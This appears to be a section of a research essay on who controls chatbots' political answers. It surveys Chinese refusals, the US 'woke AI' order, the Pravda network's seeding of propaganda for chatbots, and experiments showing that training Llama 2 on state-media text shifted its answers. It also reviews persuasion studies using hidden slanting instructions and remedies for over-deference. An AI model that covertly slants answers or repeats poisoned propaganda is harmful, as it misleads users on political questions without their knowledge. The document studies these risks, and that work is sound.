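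Censorship of the Chinese text that models learn from might explain some of the difference between Chinese and American models, but probably not all of it. If it did, asking the same questions in English should have removed most of the difference, but refusals fell by much less than that. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't just more likely to refuse questions in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, although it also came out of a university. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

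Counting refusals probably misses much of what Chinese models leave out. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that when these models would not help with a political question in English, they usually refused openly. In Chinese, they more often sent the user to official channels or gave a heavily qualified reply. Such deflections made up 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Users may mistake these deflections for real answers.

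Models from other countries refuse political questions too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked about political figures in Russian. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of the responses counted as refusals only said the model had no information about the politician, which is the honest response when that is true.

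### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers who sell to the government must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their models' answers, but the order allows exceptions for national security systems. The government's budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies had a further 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

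The order is much narrower than China's rules. An American company that ignores it may lose federal customers but can still sell to everyone else. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes the order's own statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. The order could still affect the public, because a company might find it cheaper to change the model everyone uses than to build a separate version for the government.

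A rule against slant can itself introduce slant, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no right-wing equivalent in that passage. President Biden's earlier order had warned that AI could worsen discrimination, and Brookings describes Trump's view as the inverse of Biden's. A developer that wanted to please both administrations would have had to change its idea of neutrality when the government changed.

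### Seeding the web with propaganda

People who have no control over a model can publish text in the hope that the model will be trained on it or retrieve it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, some 150 to 190 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Few people seem to read these sites, so the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suspected that the network was aimed at chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

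In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* objects that NewsGuard did not release its questions, so nobody else could repeat the test. NewsGuard asked only about claims linked to the network, and it wrote two-thirds of its prompts to provoke falsehoods or present them as facts. Its count also included answers that merely urged caution about an unverified claim. The figure may therefore show how chatbots respond when pressed on these subjects, but not how often ordinary users encounter the propaganda.

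Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. UTS (2025) reports that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references mainly to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. If the only pages about a scandal come from the people who made it up, a chatbot that searches the web may cite those pages even if nobody wrote them for chatbots. Thirteen prompts are too few to settle how common the problem is.

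A chatbot that finds propaganda through a search may stop repeating it once reliable pages appear and rank higher, but one that learned it in training may keep repeating it until the developer trains a new model. NewsGuard's test did not distinguish between the two.

### State media in the training data

The best evidence that outsiders can influence a model through its training comes from Waight and colleagues. They compared CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese portion, shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

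Commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave several models the first half of phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases word for word, which suggests that their training data included such text.

The researchers then tested the effect directly by training Llama 2, a model anyone can download, on more text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000, it called China a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. Other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Llama 2 was originally trained on relatively little Chinese, so the same articles would probably have less effect on a model trained on a great deal of it.

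Commercial models behave as this experiment would predict. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions on other subjects, the judges chose each language about equally often. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to governments where the press was less free. Good Authority reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5. Countries with different levels of press freedom also differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that state media caused the pattern, but together with the training experiment it makes a strong case.

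Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote its articles for human readers, and developers collected them along with everything else. But a government that wants to shape foreign chatbots now has evidence that flooding the web might work, at least in a language that few other countries use.

Developers can filter out known propaganda, as the makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, do with the Pravda network's sites. But blocking known government and news sites would have removed only 12 per cent of the matching Chinese documents.

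### Measuring slant

Many studies find that language models lean left, although few of their developers say they want this. The lean might come from the mix of text the models were trained on, or from the opinions of the people who rated their answers in post-training. *PoliticsBench* (2026) states that researchers understand only partly where the bias comes from. Researchers also disagree about how to measure it.

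Researchers usually measure a model's political leaning by giving it a questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, for instance, asks it to agree or disagree with statements and places it on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave this test to eight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. On average, most of the models scored as left-libertarian. But the language, instructions and answer format all significantly affected the scores, so two researchers could place the same model differently without either making a mistake.

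A questionnaire may also be a poor guide to how a model responds in ordinary conversations. If a test allows only "agree" or "disagree" on whether the rich pay too little tax, the model has to pick a side. If a user asks about this in his own words, it may set out both sides. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which the two kinds of question led to different conclusions about a model's politics. It also describes IssueBench, a test based on realistic requests for writing help, which revealed persistent biases that varied by issue.

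A single score for political bias can hide opposite slants on different subjects. After the July 2025 changes, Grok leaned right on economic questions and left on abortion. A test that averaged the two might have placed it in the centre, even though users asking about either subject would have received a slanted answer.

Other researchers compare models' answers with real political decisions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) points out that the usual questionnaires contain only 20 to 65 questions, whereas parliaments have voted on far more proposals. Comparing a model's answers with these votes shows which parties it tends to agree with. But parties sometimes vote for a bill because of a deal with a coalition partner, so their votes don't always reflect their opinions.

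Researchers can also ask people whether an answer seems slanted. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) warns that raters' own beliefs distort their judgements. A socialist and a conservative may each think a balanced answer favours the other side.

The question of what an unslanted answer would look like underlies these disagreements. One standard is average public opinion, and research cited in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship* places ChatGPT to the left of it. Another is equal space for each side, and a third is the weight of the evidence. These standards conflict whenever most people believe something the evidence contradicts, and they would give different results in different countries.

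Comparing chatbot answers over time or between languages avoids much of this difficulty. The New York Times did not have to decide where the political centre lies to find that Grok's answers had moved to the right, and Waight and colleagues did not have to define a fair answer about China to find that the Chinese and English answers differed. Outsiders can therefore show that somebody has shifted a chatbot's politics more easily than they can show that its politics are wrong, but they need a record of its earlier answers.

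## Whether control over answers is power over belief

xAI could change what Grok told people about South Africa in a few minutes. Changing what they believed about South Africa is harder, and someone who had asked about HBO was probably more puzzled than persuaded. The argument from control over answers to power over belief needs five premises:

1. The system reaches a large number of people.
2. Those people defer to it on at least some questions.
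3. Whoever controls the system can tilt its answers.
4. Most users don't notice the tilt.
5. Users have no ready alternative that would correct it.

If all five hold, the controller can change what many people believe without having to win them over openly.

Each premise is a matter of degree, so the conclusion is too. Even if everyone uses a system, its owner has no power over belief if nobody believes its answers or if other sources soon correct them. The size of ChatGPT's audience makes the premise about reach hard to dispute, and the changes to Grok's instructions do the same for the premise about tilting. The other premises are more doubtful. People accept wrong answers to puzzles and film trivia, but they may give up a political opinion less easily, because they care about it and may have held it for years.

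### Lukes on power and belief

The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three ways of having power over people in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). A company that wants to build an incinerator next to a village might defeat the villagers in an open council vote, or it might keep the council from ever discussing the plan. It might also shape what the villagers want and think, so that they believe the smoke is harmless and never object. Lukes thought political scientists had neglected this last kind of power because it leaves no visible conflict to study.

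In 1974 he held that one party exercises power over another by affecting them in ways that go against their interests. That makes power hard to identify, because somebody has to say what the villagers' real interests are. In the 2005 second edition, he treated power as a capacity, which its holder may never use or may even use for other people's good. On this view, a company could have power over belief without ever biasing an answer, and a test showing that its chatbot is fair today would not show that the company lacks that power.

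A chatbot can also influence people without giving anyone power over them. If a model leans left because of the text it learned from, it may move its users to the left even though no one at the company wanted that. The company has power only if it could choose the direction of the influence.

Owners of newspapers and broadcasters have long had this kind of power. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, the economists who studied it, put the Republican gain in towns that received the channel at 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Search engines may have similar power. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters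 by 20 per cent or more, though some of their participants were Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they hardly knew.

Most readers know roughly what their newspaper's political leaning is, but a chatbot has no declared party and usually answers in private. In these respects, a chatbot's owner is better placed than a newspaper owner to influence people without their knowing it.

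### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion used models instructed to argue for one side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position out of 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. Two of the models also wrote 200-word messages, and conversations with these models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than their messages.

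The researchers studied what makes a model persuasive. Size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

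These results both support and weaken the argument about power. Control over post-training gives a developer a powerful way to change people's opinions, but other people can develop one too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's opinion most, and sent that one. With this help, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

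The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they had tested would move people 15.9 points and get about 30 per cent of its claims wrong, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

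False claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. Someone who wants to slant a chatbot's answers could therefore do so without lies, which are the easiest kind of slant to expose.

*LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, a smaller study by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, tested written messages rather than conversations on 4,829 people. The messages increased support for policies that divide Americans, such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons, more than neutral texts did. According to Stanford Sociology, the experiments took place in late 2022 and used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so even models that are now very old could persuade people. Enríquez and colleagues report that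 the messages worked as well as messages written by people.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. A model argued for one of the two leading candidates in the United States or Polish presidential election or the Canadian federal election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a small shift but larger than video advertisements usually achieve. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) points out that the models had been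 explicitly instructed to be truthful, so a company may spread uneven errors without meaning to.

### Expert persuaders and fading effects

A nine-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person would achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, and hired professionals: canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten political issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded weren't told whether a person or an AI was writing to them.

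| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's lead came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

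Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

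Most of the change in opinion disappeared within months. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also asked for donations again, about four and a half months after the first request, and found no remaining effect. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found 36 to 42 per cent of it left after a month, and Lin and colleagues found roughly a third left after slightly more than a month.

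A two-point effect ten months after one 14-minute conversation is still surprising. Its persistence also makes it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so.

### Persuading and informing

These experiments are only partly about whether people defer to AI on politics. Someone who reads a case for rent control and is convinced by it has weighed an argument, as voters should. He defers when he accepts the figures in it because the other party states them. Since participants couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones, many must have taken the facts on trust. But participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know they were talking to an AI, so the results can't show that they trusted AI in particular.

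A chatbot that people consult for information might influence them more than an open advocate would, because they are less on their guard. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could discount what it told them. But a chatbot consulted for information might also have less influence. Someone who asks what rent control is may read two paragraphs and go back to work, without seeing the 37 claims for one side that an advocate would have produced. We therefore can't assume that a slanted assistant would have the same effect as an open advocate.

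### Assistants with a hidden slant

Fisher and colleagues came closer to the situation the argument describes. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each an assistant based on GPT-3.5. A hidden instruction made the assistant liberal or conservative for some participants, while others got a neutral version. The researchers did not tell participants that it might be biased.

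In one task, participants played the mayor of a city and divided spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed their initial plan with the assistant before making a final decision. Democrats with the conservative assistant cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans with the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group, but some other, smaller changes did not. Nearly half of the participants invited the assistant to judge for them by asking for its opinion.

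In the other task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The slanted assistants again shifted the views of participants, including those from the opposite party. But even the neutral version moved both parties in a liberal direction on two of the subjects, which shows how hard it is to build a neutral assistant for comparison.

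When Fisher and colleagues asked afterwards whether the assistant had been biased, 54 per cent of the participants who had used a biased one said it probably or definitely was, about what guessing would produce. Participants who noticed the bias changed their opinions as much as those who didn't, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation, and the budget participants divided was imaginary, so their choices had no real consequences.

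A chatbot can influence people's choices through framing alone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss American defence spending with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the subject around particular values. The framed versions changed people's budget choices without using misinformation or open partisanship.

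Ordinary models can shift people's political opinions without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 695 Americans discuss politics with one of three models that had no instructions to persuade. Support shifted towards Joe Biden and away from Donald Trump. The control group of 240 people wrote down their own thoughts instead of talking to an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models' slant from the effect of having a conversation. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. The researchers attribute this to biases the models acquired in training, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*.

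Together these experiments support the premise that people follow a slanted assistant on political questions, at least for a while and on subjects they haven't thought much about.

### How far an electorate might move

Suppose 40 per cent of voters use one AI system, a quarter of those users ask it about the issue in a coming referendum, and its slanted answers change the votes of 5 in every 100 who ask. The system would then change the votes of 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, of all voters. Among 30 million voters, that is 150,000 people.

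All three figures are invented, and the last is the least certain. The experiments measured how far opinions moved along a scale, not how many people changed their vote. Someone who goes from 20 to 33 out of 100 has moved a long way and will still vote no. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Share of the electorate moved |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 points |
| 10 per cent of voters use the system | 0.13 points |
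| 80 per cent of voters use it | 1.0 point |
| The slant changes 1 vote in 100 | 0.1 points |
| Users ask once, ten months before the vote | 0.07 points |
| Users ask every month until the vote | 0.75 points |

The last two rows depend on how quickly the effect fades. In the 2026 experiments, about a seventh of the AI's effect survived for ten months. If a third of each monthly conversation's effect survives each month and the effects add up, the total approaches one and a half times the effect of a single conversation (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on). Nobody knows whether the effects add up. A fifth conversation might repeat what the user has already heard and change nothing, or it might make a temporary effect permanent.

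If half a per cent of voters switch from one side to the other, the gap between the sides changes by a full point, which is enough to reverse only a close result. A switch of that size would have reversed Colombia's 2016 referendum, in which voters rejected a peace agreement by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. It would not have reversed Britain's vote the same year to leave the European Union, which passed by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent.

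The estimate is about as large as DellaVigna and Kaplan's figure for Fox News, so it has a precedent, but it may still be too high. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that existing attitudes and limited attention have long made it hard to change many people's opinions for good. They also think it would be hard to get people to discuss politics with an AI for 14 minutes without paying them.

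A chatbot's influence on voters fades, but that gives them only limited protection. If the effect of a slanted answer lasts three weeks, it can still change a vote when the voter reads it two weeks before the election, and the voter can't take back the ballot after changing their mind. The company also doesn't have to find its audience again, as a campaign does, because users return with new questions.

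### Whether competition would correct a slant

A user who distrusts Grok can open Claude in another tab. Competition also gives companies a reason to avoid slant, since a chatbot that argues for one party will annoy many of its customers. A rival chatbot used by 30 per cent of voters, with an equal and opposite slant, would reduce the estimate from half a point to 0.13.

The strongest objection to the claim that one company could control what a country believes is that users can consult a rival chatbot. This objection is weaker when users haven't noticed a slant, because they have no reason to check. A second chatbot also doesn't help if it has the same slant, and rival models often make the same mistakes. Competition also can't correct a slant that a government imposes on every system in the country, as China's rules could.

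Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out another limit. Even if two rival campaigns had equal access to the best persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could still decide which positions their models will argue for. Power would go to the suppliers, however many customers they had. Small models that anyone can train weaken this point, since a campaign refused by a large company could use one.

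### Rival camps

People might instead choose chatbots that share their politics, as many choose newspapers. Suppose two chatbots slant in opposite directions, and 40 per cent of voters use each one. If each shifts half a percentage point of the electorate towards its side, the effects cancel out in a referendum and neither company controls the result, but the country may be more divided than before.

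The owner of a partisan chatbot would also have fewer people to convert. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, Republicans who discussed a conservative cause with the conservative assistant shifted their views no more than those who used the neutral one, probably because they already agreed. The owner might have more influence on a new issue, where supporters don't yet know their side's position, but party leaders and talk-show hosts have that power too.

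The objection assumes that people choose a chatbot for its politics. Someone who uses whichever one came with his phone, or the one that writes the best code, may end up using a chatbot with a political slant he would never have chosen. When people choose for these reasons, a chatbot's users are politically mixed, and its owner has many more people to persuade.

### Getting caught

Crude attempts to slant a chatbot's answers tend to be discovered. Users noticed Grok's replies about South Africa within hours, and xAI had to explain them. A slant large enough to move an election has to appear in a great many answers, which researchers can compare with earlier ones. Employees can also tell reporters about it.

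But we know only about the cases that were exposed, so we can't infer from them how many subtler changes succeeded. Users are also poor at detecting slant that suits them. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which two chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions, but people thought only the one that disagreed with them was biased. A company that slanted its chatbot could therefore expect complaints mainly from its opponents, which its supporters might dismiss as partisan.

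A hidden slant can also influence most users without fooling everybody. If one affected user in 100,000 recognised the slant and publicised it, a million such conversations a day would produce ten public complaints a day, and journalists would probably investigate. Most users would still not have noticed the slant themselves, so whether it kept influencing them would depend on whether they heard the news and believed it.

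### Flattery and influence

Sycophancy seems to count against the argument, because a chatbot that agrees with its users isn't imposing its owner's views on them. If a socialist and a conservative both come away more convinced of what they already thought, the owner has moved them in opposite directions. This happened in the experiments that Enríquez and colleagues cite, where people became more extreme and more certain.

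An owner who wants to change people's minds must let the chatbot disagree with them sometimes, which may drive customers away. But flattery can also make people more likely to accept slanted answers. A farmer with strong views on fuel duty might come to trust a chatbot that agrees with him about it, and later accept its slanted answer about a bill on data centres, which he has never thought about. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require following the same users over many subjects. The company also partly controls how much its chatbot flatters people.

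### What an answer leaves out

Someone who controls a chatbot doesn't have to change people's minds about an argument if he can keep them from seeing it. In Fisher and colleagues' task on obscure subjects, about 81 per cent of opening questions just asked what the subject was, which left the assistant to decide which facts mattered. When participants discussed the budget, the slanted assistants used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative assistant stressed citizens' safety and the liberal one stressed a fairer society.

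Elise Silva, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, argued in her interview with Hendrix that finding information is never neutral, because somebody's information always gets priority over somebody else's. That is also true of libraries and newspapers. In one way a chatbot's owner has less of this power than a newspaper editor, who can put crime on the front page every day for a month. A chatbot mostly responds to questions, so its users choose the subject, but its owner has more control over what they then find out.

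Suppose one of the villagers asks a chatbot whether the incinerator is safe. The answer describes the legal limits on emissions, the filters and the homes the incinerator will heat. It doesn't mention that the company broke those limits at its last plant. Every sentence is true, so checking each one would reveal no error. The villager hasn't deferred to the chatbot on whether to support the incinerator, and may feel that he has made up his own mind, but he has relied on it to select the facts he considered.

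He could still hear about the breaches from a neighbour, a local reporter or a campaigner's leaflet, and the omission would then matter much less. But if most of the village has asked the same chatbot, fewer of his neighbours will know about the breaches.

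## Ways to limit over-deference and hidden control

Remedies for either over-deference or hidden control do little about the other. If the villager's chatbot had given a confidence level for every sentence about the incinerator, he would have known how far to rely on each one, but the answer could still have left out the company's breaches. If the operator had instead published the chatbot's instructions and let inspectors test it, hiding the breaches on purpose would have been riskier. But the chatbot could still have made an accidental error about the filters, and the villager might have believed it.

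Gutoreva and colleagues want people to hand judgement to AI only under conditions such as justified answers, signals of uncertainty and diverse sources. Researchers have tested several such features, with mixed results.

### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence would be correct. Its users could then check only the answers given with low confidence.

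In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. Some participants saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of. Everyone could open the AI's links or search the web.

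The shading made people agree with the AI slightly more often (73 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without it). Scores for each step didn't change how often people agreed, but they reduced checking. People who saw the scores opened links on about 32 per cent of questions instead of 56 per cent, and searched the web less. They may have assumed from the scores that somebody had already done the checking. No version significantly changed accuracy, which stayed between 62 and 66 per cent.

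The researchers deliberately used the scores that current methods produce, and models are often confident even when wrong. The experiment therefore tested mediocre estimates of uncertainty, and good ones might help more. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

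### Saying "I don't know"

A chatbot can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. The threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the harm equals the good, the chatbot should answer whenever its estimated chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If the harm is three times the good, that chance should be at least 75 per cent.

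Many tests of language models give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise a model's score. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research that partly blames such tests for invented answers. But models can also abstain too often. In another test the paper cites, the model that invented least when it answered refused 57 per cent of the questions it should have been able to answer.

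An occasional "I don't know" might also make people trust the chatbot's other answers more. This extra trust would be reasonable if the chatbot declined to answer mainly on questions it would have got wrong, but not if it did so haphazardly.

Nahar and colleagues found that people who saw an AI refuse some questions did not rate its other answers as more accurate than people who saw no refusals did. In the study, 599 Americans rated the AI's responses to 18 questions. Some of its answers were true and some were false, and it refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

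Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured what people did instead. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group's AI withheld it on two tasks, after instructions which explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. On the last two tasks, both groups received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option:

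| Advice accepted on the last two tasks | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant. Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of advice. When their own first choice was poor, the share of AI recommendations they accepted fell from 57 to 41 per cent among those whose AI always advised them, but rose from 61 to 67 per cent among those whose AI abstained.

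The researchers chose when the AI abstained at random, so the abstentions contained no information about its reliability. Yet the self-rated experts followed its later advice more often. Abstention could backfire if it also led these users to accept more bad advice, but the experiment didn't test this because every recommendation was sound. Their confidence in the AI's recommendations did not detectably rise, so greater trust is probably not the explanation. Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstention spared these users the effort of weighing another opinion, but they estimate that this accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points.

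### How models respond when users object

A user who suspects a mistake can say so, but then has to interpret the reply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) sent scripted objections to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The objections, such as "That's completely false" and "You're not qualified to advise on this", contained no new evidence.

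The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with another in 1.5 per cent. Their tone was much more accommodating. They apologised, praised the user or agreed with them in some way in 85 per cent of replies, and openly resisted in only 2 per cent. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59 per cent of those kept the original claim, so a user who takes an apology as a correction will often be wrong.

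On questions of fact, models were usually right to stand firm, since about 96 per cent of their first answers were correct. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent. If the DeepSeek model gives way, that is hardly evidence that its first answer was wrong.

When users objected to advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 28 per cent of replies overall, 57 per cent for health and 49 per cent for law. These referrals could reduce over-deference if people follow them up, though they may also be a way to avoid answering. The figures are approximate because another language model labelled the replies, and it agreed with a human expert only 71 per cent of the time about what had happened to the claim. Each conversation contained just one objection, so the study can't show what happens when a user keeps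 insisting.

### Cited sources

Links let users check an answer, but most people don't open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), click and hover rates for references were both below 25 per cent on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12 per cent. Users were still satisfied with the answers.

Citing sources may make a chatbot's wrong answer more convincing to people who don't read them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found that showing supporting passages raised trust the most, though only on factual or technical questions. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots' citations can misrepresent a source or refer to one that doesn't exist.

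Citations seem to work better when people can see the evidence at a glance. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a data analysis chatbot whose citations open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. People who had these citations tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate than did people who saw the underlying code or no explanation. However, these citations show a short chain of calculations, which a claim about the causes of a war doesn't have.

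### Questions and deliberate friction

Many chatbots now ask about a user's preferences before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that this made people check less, even though the questions should improve the answers and might also make the user think.

In one study, 180 people each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that somebody could install within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the assistant's three answers then broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan respected the participant's wish to install the lock themselves but scheduled delivery in two weeks.

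| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, although they didn't report more trust in it. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant's answers fit their preferences better. But acceptance of faulty answers rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones. The rise for faulty answers was concentrated where the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60 per cent of those answers, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was elsewhere. They seem to have assumed that if the assistant had asked about installation, it had also got the installation right.

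Following an answer with questions that prompt people to examine it may work better. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which such questions helped people spot flawed claims.

Designers also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Users might have to give their own answer first, or say why the AI could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse, and that doctors who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them.

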